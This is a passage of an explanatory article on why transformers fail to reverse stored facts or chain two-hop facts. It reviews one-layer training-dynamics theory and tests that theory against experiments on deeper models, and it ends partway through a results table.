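# How Transformers Learn Reversed and Two-Hop Facts, and Whether One-Layer Theory Predicts Deeper Models

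## What are reversed facts, two-hop facts and toy models?

A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. It learns many facts in training, but it cannot always use them. A model that has learned that Alice's husband is Bob may be unable to name Bob's wife. If it has also learned that Bob was born in Porto, it may still be unable to say where Alice's husband was born. Both inferences are trivial for people. Since 2024, several groups have tried to explain the two failures mathematically by working out what training does to a very small *transformer* (the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models). It is harder to determine whether their explanations also hold for large transformers.

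An *atomic fact* consists of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, "Alice's husband is Bob" can be written as (Alice, husband, Bob). In a *reversed question*, the object is given and the subject is the answer, as in "Who is Bob's wife?" The relation has to be reversed too, so "husband" becomes "wife". In the notation of *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), a fact ARB has the reversal BR⁻¹A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation, so swapping only A and B does not count. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a training method that treats both directions alike, which might turn "John is tall" into "tall is John". Reversal experiments also tend to use one-to-one relations, because a question like "Whose birthplace is Porto?" has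 thousands of right answers.

A *two-hop question* chains two atomic facts. For example, "Where was Alice's husband born?" combines the facts that Alice's husband is Bob and that Bob was born in Porto. Bob is the *bridge entity*, and his name appears in neither the question nor the answer.

The theories set out to explain failures that occur when the facts are stored in the model's weights and the model must answer immediately, without writing any text first. The *weights* are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed, and they store what the model learned in training. A user can instead put a fact in the *prompt*, the text that the model receives along with the question, and then the model only has to read it off. A model may also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call *chain of thought*. Asked where Alice's husband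 was born, it may write "Alice's husband is Bob, and Bob's birthplace is Porto". Once it has written Bob's name, only a one-hop question remains.

### How a transformer scores an answer

A transformer reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, it looks up an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe this lookup using a *one-hot vector*, a list with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Theorists often use one-hot vectors as the embeddings themselves. Two different one-hot vectors have nothing in common, so if the network treats Alice and Bob alike, it must have learned to do so in training.

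The embeddings then pass through one or more layers, each with two main parts. *Attention* computes, for every position in the text, a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. The weight on each position depends on how well its vector matches the vector at the current position. Only attention moves information between tokens, so at the end of "Alice's husband is", it has to bring in information about Alice. The *feed-forward layer* then transforms the vector at each position separately. The network adds the output of both parts to a running vector at each position, which goes on to the next layer. *Depth* is the number of layers, which Jurafsky and Martin say ranges from 12 to 96 or more.

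A transformer with several layers runs them in order, so it could in principle answer a two-hop question by getting from Alice to Bob in an early layer and from Bob to Porto in a later one. A one-layer transformer can't split the hops between layers this way.

After the last layer, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its *logit*. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose only three names can follow "Alice's husband is", and their logits are 2 for Bob, 1 for Carl and 0 for Dan. Bob's probability is then e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about 67%, with 24% for Carl and 9% for Dan.

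Training compares these probabilities with the real text. The *cross-entropy loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Here it is −ln 0.67, or about 0.4, and it would fall towards zero as Bob's probability rose towards 1. *Gradient descent* calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. With this loss, it pushes the correct token's logit up with a strength equal to 1 minus that token's probability (0.33 for Bob), and pushes each wrong token's logit down with a strength equal to that token's probability (0.24 for Carl, 0.09 for Dan).

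The loss on Bob's name depends on the score of Bob given Alice, not on the score of Alice given Bob. An update might still change the second score as a side effect if the two scores share weights, but this effect is negligible in the one-layer models that Zhu and colleagues analysed.

### The first demonstration of the reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the first failure in *The Reversal Curse*. Their main experiment needed facts no model could have seen before, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4 invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They sorted the facts into three groups of thirty. In the first group, every sentence put the name before the description, and in the second, the description came first. The third group presented each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn the general pattern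 that such sentences can be reversed. With thirty paraphrases of each sentence, there were 3,600 training examples in total.

They then *fine-tuned* GPT-3 on these sentences, meaning they trained the finished model further on new text. They tested it with phrasings it had not seen and counted only exact matches. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, scored as follows.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
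|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. A model could score zero in the right-hand column and still have partly learned the reversed fact, so Berglund and colleagues also checked whether the description made the correct name any more probable than a random name from the same data. They ran the comparison on four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the random name was slightly more probable. Other training settings, a Llama model from Meta and a larger dataset of 40,000 documents did not help either.

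Another experiment used instructions instead of biographies. Models from the Llama-1 family learned over a thousand rules, written as either "Answer this question with that answer" or "Answer with that answer when you see this question". They scored above 80% when the rule put the question first, as the test did, and below 7% when the rule put the answer first.

The best-known result is about real people, but it is weaker evidence than the results for invented celebrities, on which the argument rests. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named the parent correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though they asked ten times and counted one correct answer as success. It could name Tom Cruise's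 mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The comparison is biased because it includes only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text, and GPT-4 may have learned in training to withhold personal information. Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap, so that last concern is less serious.

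Models can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put the invented fact there, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 reversed it 100% of the time at nearly every size, and at least 96% of the time at the smallest. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a similar contrast in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was nearly perfect on reversals. After fine-tuning on the same data, it scored near zero on a test where it had only to rank the right name above three wrong ones, and where guessing would have scored about 25%. Whatever the question, the fine-tuned model ranked names it had been trained to predict above the others. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, likewise concluded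 from four reversal benchmarks that a model answers reversed questions only if something in its training made the source entity (Alice, in the family example) a target of prediction.

Lampinen and colleagues found an exception. They built a large web of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, using nonsense words for all the names, and fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, at a rate above chance. They suggest that other facts in the web let the model infer the reversals indirectly. A model that has read "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" with the help of a separate sentence saying that eagles have wings. The reversal curse appears most clearly with isolated facts, which are what the mathematical work assumes.

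The two-hop failure looks much the same. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models on invented spouses and birthplaces. The models recalled the single facts but did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of someone's spouse immediately. They could do it if they first wrote out the steps, or if the two facts had appeared together in one training document or in the prompt.

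### Why theorists study a single layer

These experiments show that the failures happen but not why, and the reason is hard to calculate in a large model. Each step of gradient descent changes all the layers at once, and the effect of changing one layer depends on the current state of all the others. No one can write down a formula for the weights of such a network after a million steps, but researchers can do so for a model with one layer and sentences of three tokens.

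The general strategy predates the reversal curse. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied "toy transformers" with at most two layers and no feed-forward part, hoping to work up to larger ones. They analyzed models that had already been trained, whereas the theories of reversed and two-hop facts deal with *training dynamics*, meaning which weights grow, which stay the same, and where training ends up.

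Toy models rely on many simplifications. Zhu and colleagues leave out the feed-forward layer. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fix the attention so that the subject and the relation each get exactly half the weight, and they choose an embedding for "wife" that is the exact negative of the one for "husband". Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, keep trainable attention but train the two parts of their model one after the other, whereas real training adjusts everything together. Each choice is defensible, but any of them could turn out to be what produces the result. A more basic problem is that a one-layer analysis can miss a mechanism entirely. Elhage and colleagues found that *induction heads*, parts of the attention mechanism that explain how their small models pick up patterns from the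 prompt, develop only in models with at least two attention layers. This is an obvious concern for two-hop questions.

People who say that a one-layer theory "holds" in deeper models may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the deep model succeeds and fails in the same cases as the toy model. A shared failure is weak evidence, because a deep network could be unable to name Bob's wife for many reasons. The zero scores Berglund and colleagues found would fit any theory that predicts a zero.

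They may mean that the internal cause is the same. If a theory attributes the failure to the score of Alice given Bob never changing during training, researchers can check whether that score has changed in the deep model. Zhu and colleagues checked both the outcome and the scores in a 24-layer transformer. However, a quantity that is a single matrix entry in the toy model may have no exact counterpart in a deep one, in which case researchers have to measure a substitute.

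Or they may mean that the deep model responds in the same way when a condition changes. This requires the theory to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Ma and colleagues prove that their one-layer model will answer reversed questions if the training data also contain sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an *identity bridge*. Such a sentence contains no information about who is married to whom, and without the theory hardly anyone would expect it to help. When they added identity bridges to the fine-tuning data of a pretrained model with a billion weights, its success on reversed questions rose from near zero to about 50%. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) had earlier applied the same method to two-hop questions. In that paper, the successes and failures of a simplified model matched those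 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI transformer, with and without identity bridges.

A match of one sort does not guarantee the others. Ma and colleagues' remedy works about half the time in the larger model, whereas their theorem implies that it should work on every reversed question. A remedy can also work for reasons other than the ones that led people to try it. Xu and colleagues report "qualitative agreement" between their theory and models of up to 8 billion weights, which could mean agreement in outcome, cause or response. Each of these claims needs different experiments to support it.

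## Why does a one-layer transformer store a fact in only one direction?

A transformer can store a fact in both directions. If some setting of its weights gives Bob a high logit after "Alice's husband is", a slightly different setting also gives Alice a high logit after "Bob's wife is". Zhu and colleagues therefore attribute the reversal curse to the weights that gradient descent reaches, not to a limit on what the network can represent. They analyzed the training of two very small models and found the same cause in both. One number in a matrix links Alice to Bob and another links Bob to Alice, and training on a sentence that starts with Alice and ends with Bob changes only the first. They call this the *asymmetry* of the weights.

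### A model with a single matrix

The simpler model predicts the next token from a single input token. Every token has a fixed embedding with d entries, and training changes only a d-by-d matrix, Θ. If x is the embedding of the input token and y is the embedding of a candidate for the next token, the candidate's logit is xᵀΘy. This formula is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each of x and y when the other is held fixed.

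Suppose the embeddings are one-hot, with the 1 in place i for x and in place j for y. All but one of the products in the formula are then zero, and the logit of y given x is the single entry Θᵢⱼ. The logit of x given y is a different entry, Θⱼᵢ. A training step on the pair (x, y) raises Θᵢⱼ and lowers the other entries in row i, which are the logits of the wrong answers. The loss on this pair does not depend on row j, which contains Θⱼᵢ, so Θⱼᵢ does not change.

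Zhu and colleagues prove their theorems for random embeddings, which are closer to real ones. Each entry comes from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, so each vector has a length of about 1 and any two are nearly at right angles. A training step with learning rate η adds η·x(y − ȳ)ᵀ to Θ, where ȳ is the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. Early in training, this raises the logit of y given x by roughly η and changes the logit of x given y by roughly η(x·y)². The dot product x·y would be zero if the vectors were exactly at right angles. With 1,000 dimensions it is typically about 0.03 in size, so the reversed logit changes by about a thousandth as much as the forward one.

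The training data consist of n pairs, which could be authors and their books. All the pairs but one appear in both orders. The last appears only as (x₁, y₁), and the test is whether the model predicts x₁ from y₁. It has therefore seen n − 1 examples of pairs that work both ways round. Theorem 1 compares the average loss on the training data, L, with the loss on the reversed test pair, Lʳᵉᵛ. At every time t during training, with high probability,

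Lʳᵉᵛ(t) / Lʳᵉᵛ(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε,

where ε is any number between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and that training has cut the training loss to a thousandth of its initial value. The reversal loss is then still at least 93% of what it was at the start.

Theorem 2 gives an absolute lower bound on the reversal loss. When the training loss first reaches any chosen target, however small, the reversal loss is still at least C, where C can be any number below log(M/2) and M is the vocabulary size. Guessing at random among M tokens gives a loss of log M, only 0.69 higher than log(M/2). So the model can fit its training data almost perfectly while the probability of the reversed answer stays at about 2/M or less.

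Both theorems need embeddings of enormous dimension. For Theorem 1 the condition is

d ≥ 10⁶ · n⁴M² · log⁴(2M) · log(64M²n²/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the permitted chance that an unlucky random draw spoils the result. With two pairs, ten tokens, and ε and δ both at 0.1, that comes to about 160 trillion dimensions. Real models have thousands. For Theorem 2 the requirement also grows without limit as C approaches log(M/2). These figures show how much room the proof needs, since it has to bound the leaks from every pair over the whole of training. They are a poor guide to when the effect appears. The leak from a single step is already tiny at 1,000 dimensions, and in their experiments on deeper transformers Zhu and colleagues still found the reversal curse when the embedding dimension was much smaller than the vocabulary.

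### The one-layer transformer

The bilinear model contains no relation at all, only pairs of tokens. Zhu and colleagues' other model reads sentences of three tokens, "A → B" or "B ← A", where the two arrows stand for a relation and its inverse, such as "husband" and "wife". They took its design from *Scan and Snap* (2023), by Tian, Wang and colleagues, a study of how attention develops during training in a one-layer transformer. (Yuandong Tian is an author of both papers.)

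In this design, the last token the model reads is the *query token*, here the arrow, and the tokens before it are *contextual tokens*. Attention takes a weighted average of the contextual tokens' one-hot vectors and scales the result to length 1. The model also has two matrices, Z and Y, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry of Z sets how strongly a given query token attends to a given contextual token. An entry of Y sets how much a given contextual token adds to the logit of a given next token, so Y_AB is how much A adds to the logit of B. A real transformer contains neither matrix. Y is the product of the embeddings, the attention layer's value matrix and the embeddings again, and Z is a similar product of the embeddings with the query and key matrices. Tian and colleagues treat every entry of Y and Z as a number that training can change freely, which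 makes the calculation possible.

In "A → B" there is only one contextual token, A. It gets all the attention whatever Z contains, and the logits for the third token are simply row A of Y. A gradient step on this sentence then changes Y by

η · a(b − α)ᵀ,

where a and b are the one-hot vectors of A and B, and α is the list of probabilities that the model currently gives to all M tokens. The product of a column and a row is a full table of numbers. Since a is zero everywhere except in A's place, every row of this table is zero except row A, which contains η(b − α). B's entry therefore rises, and every other entry in the row falls.

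Take a vocabulary of ten tokens, a learning rate of 0.5, and a matrix Y that is zero throughout. All ten tokens start with a probability of 0.1. The first step adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45 to row A at B, and takes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 from each of the other nine entries in that row. Row B does not move. Repeating the step gives these values:

| Steps on "A → B" | Row A, at B | Row A, elsewhere | Probability of B after "A →" | All of row B | Probability of A after "B ←" |
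|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 15.5% | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.10 | 22.7% | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 2.90 | −0.32 | 73.6% | 0 | 10% |

As long as no training sentence starts with B, the training loss does not depend on row B, so its gradient there is exactly zero. More training or a different learning rate therefore will not help the model learn the reversed fact. Neither will an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient, because rescaling a gradient of zero leaves it at zero.

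Lemma 2 and Theorem 3 generalize this arithmetic. Some pairs of entities appear in training in both directions, some only as "A → B", and some only as "B ← A", with N sentences in all. The model trains on one sentence at a time, and only the third token counts towards the loss. The proof assumes a vocabulary size M much larger than 100 (so the ten-token example is only an illustration) and a learning rate η below 1 but well above M^−0.99. After t steps, with t on the order of N ln M / η, the entry Y_AB for a training sentence is at least about ln(Mηt/N). It grows logarithmically because each update is proportional to 1 minus B's probability, and this difference shrinks as the model learns. Any row whose token never came first in a training sentence is still exactly zero.

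Theorem 3 translates these entries into probabilities. After somewhat longer training, the model gives the right answer to a trained question a probability of at least 1 − (M − 1)(Mηt/N)^−c, where c is a positive constant. This bound tends to 1 as t grows. For a question in the untrained direction, the right answer has a probability of at most 1/M.

This matches what Berglund and colleagues saw in GPT-3, where the right name was no more probable than a random one. But in the theorem's setting, the model has no way to learn the reversed facts. The pairs that appear in both directions are included so that the model could learn that ← undoes →, but it has nowhere to store such a rule. Training on sentences about Carl and Diana changes Carl's and Diana's rows but not Bob's.

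### What the proof assumes

The theory assumes that each entity is a single token that no other entity shares. Real names usually take several tokens and share some of them, so training on a sentence about one Mary would change a row that other Marys use. Zhu and colleagues tried longer names in their experiments but leave the theory for them to future work.

The analysis assumes that the weights start at zero. Tian and colleagues justify this by noting that in practice Y and Z start as dot products of independent random vectors, which are small. With a small random start, row B would keep its initial values and the probability of the reversed answer would stay near 1/M, so the result doesn't require exact zeros. But a pretrained model's scores for what follows Bob are far from zero before fine-tuning, so the 1/M figure no longer applies. In that case, the argument implies only that fine-tuning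 on "Alice's husband is Bob" leaves Alice's score given Bob roughly unchanged.

The assumption that Y is a free matrix is harder to defend. In a real transformer, Y_AB and Y_BA both depend on the embeddings of A and B and on the same value matrix, so a training step that raises one can change the other. Zhu and colleagues accept that the two may be related "to some extent" but argue that the correlation is weak. The bilinear model supports this, because only Θ is trained and a change to Θ that raises one entry has little effect on the other when the embeddings are nearly orthogonal. But the model holds the embeddings fixed, so it doesn't cover the effect of training them. Ma and colleagues later split the merged matrix into two factors, which makes a large difference once the training data includes identity bridges.

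Finally, the query token does not attend to itself. It sounds like a technicality, but it removes the relation from the model.

### How much depends on ignoring the relation?

The arrow is the query token in both "A →" and "B ←". It can influence the answer only by directing attention, and there is only one contextual token to attend to. The model therefore gives the same probabilities after "A →" and "A ←", or after A followed by anything else. If it learns that Alice's husband is Bob, it will also predict Bob as her wife and as her birthplace. It also can't learn two facts about one subject. If it were trained equally on (Alice, husband, Bob) and (Alice, birthplace, Porto), it would end up giving each answer a probability of one half for both questions. The reversal data avoid this problem because each entity comes first in at most one sentence. So for three-token sentences, the one-layer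 transformer is the bilinear model with one-hot embeddings and an added arrow that has no effect.

An ordinary transformer does use the relation, because it adds the output of attention to the query token's own vector. Tian and colleagues describe how to put this addition, the *residual connection*, back into their model. The input to Y is then the sum of A and the arrow, scaled to length 1, so each has a weight of about 0.71. In the ten-token example, the first step on "A → B" now raises the entry at B by 0.32 in both row A and the arrow's row. Row B is still zero, because B was not part of the input.

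The model still fails the reversed question. Other training sentences, such as "D ← C", change the row of the backward arrow. Each raises the score of its own answer, here C, and lowers the score of A, which never follows this arrow in training. When asked "B ←", the model therefore gives higher probability to names that have followed the arrow before, and A's probability falls below 1/M. The bound in Theorem 3 still holds, but the distribution over the whole vocabulary is no longer flat. This is much closer to what Lampinen and colleagues saw in Gemini, which after fine-tuning ranked the names it had been trained to predict above the others.

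Ma and colleagues prove a related result for a one-layer model that gives exactly half its attention to the relation. They train it on forward facts alone and analyze the solution that gradient descent approaches, assuming there is only one. On a reversed question, the correct name has exactly the same logit as every other name of the same kind, so the model still cannot reverse a fact even when the relation affects the answer.

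The relation does change the kind of wrong answer to expect. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) reports on a one-layer attention model that learned facts about 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers for each relation. The loss started at the level of a uniform guess over all the answers, then plateaued at log 8, where the model's answers fitted the relation but ignored the subject, and only later fell to zero. A version with softmax attention and random embeddings went through a similar stage, which the paper calls "hallucination". A model that can use the relation thus learns it before it learns which subject goes with which answer, whereas Zhu and colleagues' three-token model cannot learn the relation at all. Their theorem predicts both a uniform guess and an unchanged link from Bob to Alice. The uniform guess is less likely to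 carry over to a realistic model, so it matters that their 24-layer experiment examined the logits as well as the loss.

The direction of prediction matters far more than the relation token does. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* uses the same kind of merged matrix to analyze *masked diffusion models*, which learn to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. When such a model trains on "A is B", it also has to predict a blanked-out A from a visible B. The paper proves that a gradient step on this task strengthens the link from B to A. The same link helps the model complete "B is …", provided the model gives B enough attention. A left-to-right model trained on "A is B" never has to predict A from B, because B comes after A.

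### What attention does when a relation takes two tokens

Z has no effect in three-token sentences, so Zhu and colleagues also consider relations that take two tokens, R₁ and R₂, which together might mean "is the friend of". This relation is its own inverse, so "A R₁ R₂ B" reverses to "B R₁ R₂ A". The query token is now R₂, the contextual tokens are A and R₁, and Z determines how much attention each contextual token gets.

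For this they rely on a theorem by Tian and colleagues about *distinct* tokens, which occur with only one next token, and *common* tokens, which occur with several. Under the theorem's assumptions, training increases the attention to distinct tokens, and if there is a single common token, the attention to it falls. R₁ occurs in every sentence, whichever friend comes next, so attending to it only makes sentences with different answers look alike. Because A identifies the answer, R₂ attends to it more and more during training, and the sentence comes to resemble the three-token case. Tian and colleagues also saw attention concentrate on fewer tokens in the lowest layer of one-layer and three-layer transformers that they trained on Wikipedia text.

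Zhu and colleagues' argument for four-token sentences is looser than their argument for three-token sentences, which needs none of the following assumptions or approximations. If the share of R₁ in the scaled input is c, any two sentences overlap by c², and the argument requires c to be much smaller than 1/√N. For 10,000 sentences, that means well under 0.01. They also analyse updates to a combined matrix, with a separate row for each sentence's answer, rather than gradient descent on Y itself. Nobody can train this matrix directly, but it behaves almost like Y when c is that small. The theorem they borrow also assumes weak correlations between sentences, a Y that learns much faster than Z, and very long sentences, whereas these have only two contextual tokens each.

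The model would store the fact in only one direction even if attention were less sharp. A training step on "A R₁ R₂ B" changes only the rows of Y for the contextual tokens, A and R₁. If R₁ keeps some of the attention, its row also affects the answer to the reversed question, but it adds the same scores whichever friend the question is about. Only row B could single out A, and it is still zero.

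## Does the one-way storage appear in deeper transformers?

A 24-layer transformer has no row B, so any link it stores between Alice and Bob may be spread across the attention and feed-forward weights of many layers. The one-layer theorems do not cover how training on "Alice → Bob" would change those weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained deep networks from scratch on the kind of data used in their theory.

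### The 24-layer test

Every sentence had three tokens, and every name was a single token. They drew two groups of 200 names from a vocabulary of 800 tokens and paired them at random. For 140 of the 200 pairs, the training data included both "A → B" and "B ← A". For the other 60, they put one of the two sentences in the training data and kept the other for the test, which gave 340 training sentences and 60 test sentences. The network used the GPT-2 architecture, with 24 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. They trained it for 3,000 passes through the data and averaged the loss curves over ten random seeds.

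The training loss fell almost to zero, but the loss on the reversed sentences stayed near or rose above that of a uniform guess (about 6.7 for 800 tokens). Training on the 140 two-way pairs did not help the network reverse the other 60.

Zhu and colleagues then gave the trained network a single name, with no arrow after it, and recorded the logit of every possible partner. For the two-way pairs, the true partner's logit was large whichever name went in. For the one-way pairs, it was large in the trained direction and close to zero in the other. The matrix Y in the one-layer theory has the same pattern.

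The deep network matches the one-layer model in its outputs, which give more detail than a loss curve. But Alice's logit given Bob is a single weight in the one-layer model, while in the deep network it depends on all 24 layers. The deep network's logit would be near zero if no weight linking Bob to Alice had ever changed, but also if an early layer held such a link and the later layers failed to pass it on. Telling these apart would require tracking or altering the weights and internal vectors directly.

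The strong *weight decay* that Zhu and colleagues used adds another doubt. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At their full learning rate, a weight that received no gradient would lose about 0.9% of its value per step and half within 80 steps. A link that training had strengthened by accident could therefore have faded before anyone measured the logits. The loss curves make this less likely, since the reversed answers never became probable.

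The failure appeared with 12, 24 and 48 layers, and with vocabularies from 20 tokens (nine training sentences and one test sentence) to 2,000. It persisted when the network encoded word order differently and when names had two or three tokens, some of them shared between entities. It also appeared whether the embeddings were fixed or trained. After training, most pairs of embeddings were still nearly at right angles, as the bilinear model assumes.

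Zhu and colleagues also tested facts given in the prompt. Each sentence stated a fact and then its reversal, in the form "A R B ⇔ B R⁻¹ A", and the network had to predict the last token. It succeeded on combinations of A and B unseen in training. But the last token always matches the first, so the network could pass by copying the first token without learning anything about inverse relations. The test does show that the architecture can produce the right name when that name is in the prompt.

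More direct evidence about storage comes from models that *can* reverse facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models to fill in masked words, which made reversal possible, and compared the feed-forward layers' internal states for a fact and its reversal. The two states were far apart, suggesting that the model stored them as separate entries. With standard next-token training, both models trained from scratch and Google's 4-billion-weight Gemma-3 scored nearly 0% on reversals in the same benchmarks. These results are consistent with each direction needing its own training, although comparing the internal states this way would not detect a complicated, nonlinear link between the two entries.

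### A study that found inversion

The 24-layer network may have had too few examples, only 140, to learn what an inverse relation is. In January 2026, a different Zhu, with Liu and colleagues, reported in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* that transformers do learn this once they have enough examples. They generated thousands of small *knowledge graphs*, which are sets of connected atomic facts. Each graph described three invented people, each with a job. One inverse relation, such as father and son, connected the first person to the second, and one symmetric relation, such as friend, connected the second to the third. Names had three parts, each from a pool of 100 tokens.

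Each training graph contained seven facts, including both directions of each relation between people. There were always 500 test graphs, each with five facts because it kept only one direction of those relations. A program turned each graph into several paragraphs, usually ten, with varied wording and the sentences in random order. The networks trained on all the paragraphs, then on questions about the training graphs only. Most networks had 12 layers, but the study also included networks with one, two, three and more than 30 layers.

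With enough training data, a 12-layer network suddenly learned to invert relations stated in the prompt, even between people who had not appeared in its training data. Given "Carl is the father of Dan. Dan is the son of", the network almost never produced "Carl" after training on 2,000 two-way graphs, but it was right 18% of the time with 5,000 graphs and 95% with 10,000. Varied wording also mattered. With 10,000 graphs but only one paragraph for each, accuracy was 13.5%. When the prompt ended in a question instead of an unfinished sentence, the jump came only after 20,000 graphs. A pretrained GPT-2 also needed more data, with accuracy rising from 38% after 30,000 graphs to 99% after 50,000.

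Adding layers helped up to a point. On unfinished sentences, one-layer models scored about 10% and three-layer models about 85%. Two-layer models could also reach about 85%, but needed more than 10,000 graphs. The gap between one layer and two would make sense if the models used something like induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found only in models with at least two attention layers. Zhu, Liu and colleagues did not look for such heads. They do warn that shallow matching may solve some of these prompts. In the Carl and Dan example, the answer is whichever of the two people in the prompt was not just named.

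### The order of the names

Zhu, Liu and colleagues also report success with stored facts. After training on test graphs that contained only "Carl is the father of Dan", with no sentence stating that Dan was Carl's son, the network answered "Who is the son of Carl?" correctly more than 95% of the time. This looks like the inversion that the 24-layer network in the earlier study could not perform.

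But the question keeps the order of the training sentence, with Carl first and Dan as the answer, so a link from Carl to Dan is enough to answer it. The one-layer model of Zhu, Huang and colleagues would pass this test without storing anything about fathers or sons, because its answer depends only on the row for Carl. The graphs make this shortcut easy because, in the test paragraphs, only one other person ever follows Carl in a sentence about him, so the network can ignore the relation and name that person.

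The true counterpart of the 24-layer test is a question that gives Dan and asks for Carl. Zhu, Liu and colleagues asked such questions too, and accuracy was far lower. They varied the relation and the order separately, which makes this their most useful experiment:

| Training sentence | Question | Answer | Order of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl is the father of Dan | Who is the son of Carl? | Dan | Same |
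| Carl is the father of Dan | Dan is the son of who? | Carl | Reversed |
| Dan is the friend of Eric | Who is the friend of Dan? | Eric | Same |
| Dan is the friend of Eric | Eric is the friend of who? | Dan | Reversed |

The network did no better on symmetric relations, such as "friend", than on inverse relations, such as "father" and "son". Both scored about the same when the order matched, and both did much worse when it was reversed. If the network had failed because it did not know that "son" is the inverse of "father", it should have done better with "friend", which is its own inverse. One-way storage predicts the drop for both kinds of relation, so here the deep network responds to a change of conditions as the theory predicts. However, these results come from single training runs.

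Zhu, Liu and colleagues conclude that training on both orders largely removes the gap, but their evidence is weak. They trained the network on job facts in both orders, such as "chef is the job of Carl" and "Carl works as a chef", and found nearly equal scores on "What is the job of Carl?" and "Carl's job is what?" Both questions require the network to recall the job from the person's name, so the comparison tests the effect of wording, but not whether the network can recall the person from the job.

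Accuracy on the order-matched questions about stored facts fell as the number of two-way graphs in training grew, and was below 5% with 200,000 graphs, even as inversion in the prompt improved. A network of fixed size probably had too many names to remember, since adding layers restored much of the accuracy. Networks with one or two layers did badly on these questions with almost any amount of data. They had to combine three shared tokens before they could identify anyone, a step that is missing from the one-layer theory.

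One number still doesn't fit. Asked "Who is the father of Dan?", a reversed question about a stored fact, the 12-layer network was right about half the time at its best. In the experiment by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, the reversed answer never did better than a guess. The paragraphs probably explain the difference. A paragraph may mention Dan's job or his friend first and then say that Carl is a chef. The network then has to predict Carl's name with Dan's already in view, which is training in the reversed direction. With five sentences in random order, Carl's name appears somewhere after Dan's in 11 paragraphs out of 12. The isolated three-token sentences of the earlier study never gave the network this opportunity. (The example of a test paragraph printed by Zhu, Liu and colleagues even states both directions outright. This contradicts their description of the data and is probably a slip,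 because a network trained on both directions should not show such a large gap.)

### Can enough two-way examples teach stored reversal?

The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to, but neither settles whether more two-way facts would eventually let a network reverse isolated ones. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already trained an eight-layer transformer on 10,000 pairs, half of them in both directions, and it scored 0.0% on the missing reversals.

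In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, generally with 12 layers, on 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities and on the reversals of all but 200 of those facts. The networks scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals, though they could reverse the same facts when the prompt contained them. This is a harder case for the one-layer explanation than the 24-layer test, because each entity took part in facts under 20 relations. The equivalent of row B therefore received plenty of training from other sentences, but none that pointed to the right answer.

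Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained standard GPT-2-style transformers that did learn to reverse stored facts, although the results so far suggest that more data would not help. They used six pairs of inverse relations and two separate groups of entities. For the first group, the training data contained every fact in both directions. For the second, it contained one direction of each fact, chosen at random, and they tested the models on the missing direction. Every entity had its own embedding, as in the 24-layer test.

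They scored the networks by *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by the rank the network gives each correct answer. A correct answer ranked first counts as 1, and one ranked second counts as 1/2. Random ranking would score less than 0.01.

| Layers | 2,500 two-way entities | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| 6 | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.951 | 0.861 |
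| 12 | 0.810 | 0.878 | 0.951 | 0.960 |
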